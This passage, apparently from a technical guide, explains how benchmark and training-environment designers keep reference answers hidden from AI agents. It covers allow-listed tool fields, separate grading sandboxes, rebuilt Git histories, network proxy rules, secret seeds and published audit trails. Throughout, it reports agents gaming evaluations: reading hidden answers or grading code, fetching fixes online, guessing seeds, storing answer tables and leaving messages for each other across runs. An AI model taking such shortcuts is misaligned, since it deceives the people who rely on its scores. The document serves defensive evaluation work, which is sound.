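A transcript may not show a leak that the agent ignored, such as the unopened answer folder in AutoLab's table-joining task. Mohl and colleagues suggest also running agents that try to cheat, so that more of the available shortcuts appear in the transcripts.

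An agent that knows the answer may leave little trace of this in its transcript. To create test cases for their scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct solution in instructions that the scanners could not see, and in some versions told the agents not to reveal it. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agent had the solution. Agents often worked on the task honestly and sometimes failed with a solution of their own.

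Recall from training is harder still to detect, because the answer never appears in an observation. The dtale key stood out only because the model wrote that it already knew the key. If a model remembers an answer but presents it as a deduction, the transcript may look like good reasoning. An evaluator can ask the question again without files or tools, but a correct reply proves recall only if the model couldn't have worked it out. The test is therefore more convincing for an arbitrary detail, such as the exact name of a parameter in the original fix, than for the answer to a mathematics problem.

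## How do designers keep hidden information hidden?

Designers get more lasting protection by deciding what information the agent may receive and blocking everything else than by deleting leaked files. After a leaked file is deleted, an agent that relied on it may find the same answer elsewhere.

### Permitted fields and safe error messages

The refund-desk tool leaked because it returned the whole database row. The obvious repair deletes the bad field:

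```
row = database.find(order_id)
del row["expected_decision"]
return row
```

This works until a colleague adds `score_so_far` to the table, because the tool will return that too. A safer version names the fields that the agent may see:

```
VISIBLE = ["order_id", "item", "price", "paid_with", "delivered", "today"]

row = database.find(order_id)
return {field: row[field] for field in VISIBLE}
```

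New columns now stay hidden until someone adds them to the list. A developer may forget a field that the agent needs, such as the delivery date, and make the task unsolvable. But that mistake is easier to notice than a leak, because it makes capable agents fail.

The list of permitted fields does not restrict what goes in those fields, so a `notes` field could still contain "refund completed, case closed". It is safer to keep the grader's data in a separate database that the shop's tools cannot open. Developers can also put a unique marker in every hidden field, call all the tools, and reject the build if the marker appears in an observation.

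Error messages need two versions, one for the agent and one for the log:

```
try:
    observation = issue_refund(order_id, amount)
except CustomerServiceError as error:
    observation = error.public_message    # Unknown order number.
except Exception as error:
    private_log.write(error)              # expected 64.00, got 46.00
    observation = "Internal error."
```

The agent still gets the messages that a real shop would show its staff, but it learns nothing about the reference answer from an unexpected failure. The log has to be stored outside the sandbox so that the agent can't open it. But a vague message can leave an agent unable to correct an honest mistake, so designers need to write a useful public message for every error that a real worker could fix.

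### Models that write questions or play the user

Designers can withhold the answer from the language model that words a question, so that the model cannot reveal it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this when testing agents on the records of a simulated company. One question might be whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. A program works out the answer from the company's event log and access rules, and the language model that words the question gets only details such as the person, the date and the type of event.

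A second program rejects any question that contains the answer, a hint at the answer or a document's identifier. If the model's questions keep failing this check, GroundEval uses a fixed template. GroundEval also limits how many questions concern the same person or type of event, balances the kinds of answer and shuffles the questions. Otherwise, an agent might learn that questions about one employee usually have the answer "no".

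Flynt gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the 96 questions with and without access to the records. A small difference in scores would suggest that an agent can guess answers from the wording.

| Type of question | Score without records | Score with records |
|---|---|---|
| Could this person have known? | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Did one event cause another? | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Did an expected event happen? | 0.487 | 0.359 |

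The model did worse with the records than without them on two of the three types. For the first two types, Flynt attributes much of the model's score without records to patterns in the wording, so the controls did not remove every hint. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the model searched the records badly. In one case it concluded that a page did not exist without opening the document that would have shown otherwise. An agent that used the records well would make a better comparison.

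The same rule applies to simulated users. The model playing the refund-desk customer needs information about what she bought, what is wrong with it and what she wants, but not the shop's procedure or the reference solution. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that access to the reference query increased leakage on most of their datasets. Without the solution, the simulated customer may give a reply the grader was not designed to handle, so someone has to check that the task is still solvable.

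### Moving the answers out of the sandbox

An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents manage their memory over several sessions, found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including hidden answers and reference solutions. The designers moved the agents into containers that hold no copy of the benchmark's repository, solutions or logs.

The designers then tested the repair by planting a file that the agent should not be able to read. They confirmed that the agent couldn't read it and could still do its work. If the container is unavailable, the harness records a failure instead of running the agent without protection. The designers claim only to have isolated the files, since the agents still have network access.

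Hidden tests are harder to protect because the grader has to run them on the agent's work. Harbor, the harness that now runs Terminal-Bench, uses the simplest solution, which is to copy the tests into the container only when grading begins. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that the new task format prevents a common mistake in the old one, where task authors copied the tests into the container image.

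Late delivery doesn't fully protect the tests if they arrive in the agent's own container, because a program that the agent left running could read them. Harbor (2026) therefore added an option to grade in a second sandbox. For a version of the refund desk that saves its results to a file, the task's settings would include:

```
artifacts = ["/work/refunds.json"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
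```

When the agent finishes, Harbor copies the listed file to a second sandbox, which holds the tests. The agent's sandbox never contains the tests. The grader can check only what Harbor copies, so the task must save everything relevant to a file. The grader cannot, for example, test a web server that the agent left running.

Terminal-Bench adopted this separation in version 3.0. It also keeps the copied files, so its maintainers can regrade old runs after correcting a test.

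### Keeping the answers from the agent's code

Even in a separate sandbox, the agent's program usually runs alongside the expected answers during testing. The agent has stopped by then, but its program could still read the answers and return them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that prevents this by separating test execution from grading.

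In one DeepSWE task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. SplitBench sends the expression to a fresh container with no network access, where the agent's code runs and returns a value. A trusted program outside that container compares the value with "ace", so even code that takes over the whole container won't find the answer stored there.

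Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this design. Each conversion cost a median of about $10 and took a median of just under two hours. When the original grader and SplitBench marked the same work, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons.

The conversion itself can create a leak. In a chess task, an AI converter wrote the expected moves in a comment in the grading code, and an AI reviewer missed it. The researchers found the leak when they gave an attacking agent the grading code, which was supposed to be safe to publish, and the agent read the answer in it. They recommend that a person review each conversion unless the designers run a similar attack on every task.

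### The Avalon-M1 threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts of a system designers can still trust. For the environments used to train Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues assumed that the model would use any ability the environment gave it. The agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox, so they could change almost any file there, including the compiler and system libraries. The team therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox, only the software that enforces its boundary, the server that runs the environment, and outside services such as the network proxy.

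Zarov and colleagues derived four rules from this:

1. *Keep references outside.* The server stores the reference answers and brings in hidden tests only to grade a submission. Where agents had been able to find the tests, the repaired environments put them in a randomly named folder and delete them afterwards.
2. *Check where the work came from when building it.* If the task is to write a program from scratch, the environment inspects the source code and the build before running anything. Watching the program run would not reveal a table of copied answers inside it.
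3. *Judge from outside whether files have changed.* The server compares the sandbox's tools and test inputs with a list made during set-up. It uses a timestamp that the agent cannot reset.
4. *Enforce network rules outside.* The agent cannot change a rule that a proxy outside the sandbox applies.

The first and last rules prevent leaks, while the other two mainly deal with copied work and tampering. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the third rule, though they had not seen an agent exploit it. The server gets its list from tools inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of them in a coordinated way could hide its changes.

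SplitBench also considered building and grading everything on the environment server, so that an agent's tampering with its sandbox could not affect the grade. But the server holds the reference answers, has network access and serves every session at once, so running the agent's code there would put untrusted code next to the information it must not see. SplitBench instead runs the code in a third place, separate from the sandbox and the server, that has neither the answers nor a network connection.

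The team decided that three other designs were not sufficient on their own. Restricting the finished program while it runs does not stop it from using answers already stored inside it. Using the sandbox to verify its own checking tools is circular. And if grading stopped with an error whenever a restriction failed, an agent could avoid being graded by deliberately breaking the restriction.

### Rebuilding a repository's history

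A designer can remove later commits from a Git repository by deleting every branch, tag and log entry that leads to them, but one forgotten tag leaves them accessible. It is more reliable to start with an empty repository and copy in only what the agent may have.

With the Django example used earlier, a designer could do this outside the sandbox:

```
git -C original branch start 3a9f192        name the task's starting commit
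git init task                               create an empty repository
git -C task fetch --no-tags ../original start   copy that commit and its past
git -C task checkout -b main FETCH_HEAD     make it the current version
```

The new repository keeps the legitimate earlier history but never receives the repair. Only the folder `task` then goes into the sandbox.

Tasks with artificially inserted bugs need a different safeguard because the answer is in the repository's earlier commits. In SWE-smith, the last commit contained the correct code. Committing the bug would make `git diff` show no changes, but the agent could still go back one commit. The designer has to make the buggy version the first commit and remove the earlier history.

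Zarov and colleagues rebuilt their repositories so that nothing after the task's starting commit remained reachable. In OpenSWE, many agents then fetched the fix from GitHub instead. An auditor who checked only whether agents searched the commit history would have concluded that the repair worked.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that designers should "close the property, not the symptom." The property here is that the agent cannot obtain the later code by any route, and the commit history is only one route.

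### Choosing what the network allows

Switching off the network is the most reliable way to stop an agent from downloading the answer. In a stock-trading task in *EdgeBench*, an agent tried to search the web for the target data, but the network block stopped it. Many coding tasks require installing software, though, so their designers have to allow some connections.

According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, a task can have full network access, no access or access only to named hosts. Task authors can set different rules for set-up, the agent's run and grading. For example, a task might download its software during set-up and then block the agent from everything except the service that runs its model. If the sandbox cannot enforce the requested rule, Harbor does not start the run.

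A list of hosts is often too coarse. The public Go registry serves packages for thousands of projects, but it also serves later commits of the project the agent is supposed to repair. Copies of the project under other owners' names may also contain the fix. Harbor's list accepts only host names and network addresses, so it can only allow or block the whole registry.

Zarov and colleagues built a proxy that can distinguish individual pages and types of request. Its rules for a Go task might look like this invented example, in which the first matching rule applies:

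```
deny    proxy.golang.org/github.com/acme/refunds/*
deny    proxy.golang.org/github.com/*/refunds/*
allow   proxy.golang.org/*
deny    everything else
```

The agent can install other packages but cannot download the project or its copies. The second rule may also block an unrelated project called "refunds", and neither rule blocks a copy with a different name. Designers therefore need to know each task to write such rules. For machine-learning tasks, Zarov and colleagues allow software packages and trained models but block Hugging Face datasets, which might contain the test labels.

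The proxy applies one set of rules during set-up and switches to another before the agent's first command. It closes every connection opened under the old rules so a download started during set-up can't continue into the run. When it blocks a request, it immediately returns the reason, because a program that gets no reply may wait until the agent runs out of time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, blocks all outside connections by default on its platform. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a container with hidden tests or reference solutions can be cut off from the network entirely, even if the agent's container is online. The harness reaches the isolated container through a separate channel that the agent cannot use.

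Network rules for the sandbox do not cover tools that run elsewhere. Many model providers offer a web search that runs on their own computers, so an agent in a sealed sandbox could still use it to find the fix. Houlamy and colleagues switch such tools off by default. An approved service can also carry information between runs. Houlamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's internal tests, in which agents used a shared package service to leave messages for one another. Preventing this requires a fresh copy of the service for each run, or one that the agent can read but not write to.

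### Feedback, seeds and fresh tasks

If the task gives the agent feedback, designers can limit how much each reply reveals and how often the agent may submit, as EdgeBench does. These limits slow an agent that is trying to extract the answers, but also one that is learning legitimately.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on improving other AI systems, uses separate tasks for feedback and for the final score. While the agent works, the grader returns scores and full transcripts from a set of validation tasks. The agent then chooses one version of its system, and the grader runs it once on hidden test tasks without showing the agent the results. An agent can overfit the validation tasks, but this won't raise its final score unless the same shortcut works on the test tasks. Running the final test only once makes the score noisier, so the test set needs enough tasks to average out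 luck.

Random seeds need similar protection. In the bandit task that Shao and colleagues constructed, one agent found a working seed by trial and error. Drawing a 128-bit seed from a secure source would give

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possibilities. At a billion guesses per second, checking them all would take about $10^{22}$ years. The number generator must use the whole seed, because one that keeps only 32 bits leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which the same agent could check in about four seconds. The harness can save the seed outside the sandbox so that researchers can repeat the experiment later.

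Hiding the seed is not enough if every submission faces the same one, as happened in EdgeBench's walking-robot task. EdgeBench's designers now test such tasks on several hidden seeds, which makes it harder to tune a robot for a single course.

Shuffling the columns fixes the causal-discovery leak, as long as the grader keeps a record of the original order. The seed must also be secret, or the agent could reverse the shuffle.

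Superficial changes to a task may not stop an agent from using stored answers. In Zarov and colleagues' C-compiler environment, changing names and spacing did not defeat the agent's table of stored answers. Rewriting numbers and adding redundant brackets and empty statements raised the share of programs that the table missed from 0% to 98.6%, but an agent could presumably learn to ignore those changes too. Zarov and colleagues consider using new programs for every build the only complete fix.

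Fresh tasks need a reliable way to compute each new answer, and they may vary in difficulty, which makes it harder to compare agents tested on different sets. A designer can instead give both agents the same new set and then retire it. Shao and colleagues also warn that refreshing the tasks may leave the leak in place. For example, new refund cases will still leak if the harness puts the answer in the order record.

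### When isolation changes the task

Most programmers can read documentation, search for error messages and install libraries. A sealed sandbox blocks some of this, so an agent's score in it may reflect working conditions that few programmers share.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access because its designers argue that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. The designers tell agents not to look for solutions to the specific task and call this "surprisingly effective". Other tests have found that such instructions reduce cheating but don't end it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

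The results from SplitBench suggest that isolation need not hinder agents much. Two agents each attempted the 180 converted tasks twice under the original harness and twice under SplitBench, which limited their network access and switched off the provider's web search. Together they passed 525 attempts (about 73%) under the original harness and 517 (about 72%) under SplitBench. The difference is small enough to be chance. It also combines the effects of losing useful tools and closing leaks, so it doesn't measure exactly how much isolation hinders agents.

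These totals leave out 14 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, which Houlamy and colleagues could not convert because they were incompatible with SplitBench's design. Some required a running service, special system privileges or a certain speed. A benchmark that dropped all such tasks would be easier to protect but would no longer test some ordinary computing work.

Designers can often restore the useful part of the internet without the answers by supplying documentation from the right date, a local copy of the package registry without the later releases, or a dated archive like FutureSim's. These resources take work to build and maintain. An easier option is to run the benchmark both open and sealed and publish both scores with their conditions. The sealed score measures what the agent can do without finding a published solution, and the open score measures what it can do with all its usual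 resources.

### Publishing an audit trail

Readers cannot tell from a score which of these precautions the benchmark's designers took. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would explain how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what they did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. Developers would also report a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

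OpenAI announced that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish a label for each task. Other developers therefore can't calculate their scores on the remaining 70%. Dropping 30% of the 731 tasks would leave about 512. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error would rise only from about 1.5 to 1.8 points, a small loss of precision in exchange for removing tasks known to be faulty.

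A second score on only the cleaner tasks can also mislead, because those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. Every model needs to be scored on the same subset. If evaluators remove a task only for the models that used a leak on it, the models are scored on different tasks and the comparison is unfair.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about how it chose or checked the tasks. Keeping the tasks private protects the answers, and a company could still publish the number of tasks, the review process and the share of runs with suspected leaks. Publishing full transcripts is riskier because later agents may find them on the web. Evaluators can instead give outside auditors private access to them.

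### Auditing again

An audit applies to the agents and software that the auditors examined. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating it whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. In SWE-bench, for example, later commits were available long before anyone noticed an agent using them.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and AI reviewers to examine Terminal-Bench 2.0, a carefully reviewed benchmark, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their ranking stayed almost the same. The rise suggests that many of the defects had made tasks unfairly hard, so the result supports regular maintenance but doesn't measure leakage.

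Terminal-Bench now tests each proposed task with an agent that tries to cheat. It also uses version numbers to show which old results remain valid. If the first number changes, developers must run their agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, they can keep their results.

After fixing an observation leak, designers normally have to run the agent again. If the grader was too lenient, they can correct it and regrade the same files. But if the agent read `expected_decision` during the run, its refund will still pass when regraded, and designers can't tell from the saved work what the agent would have done without that field.
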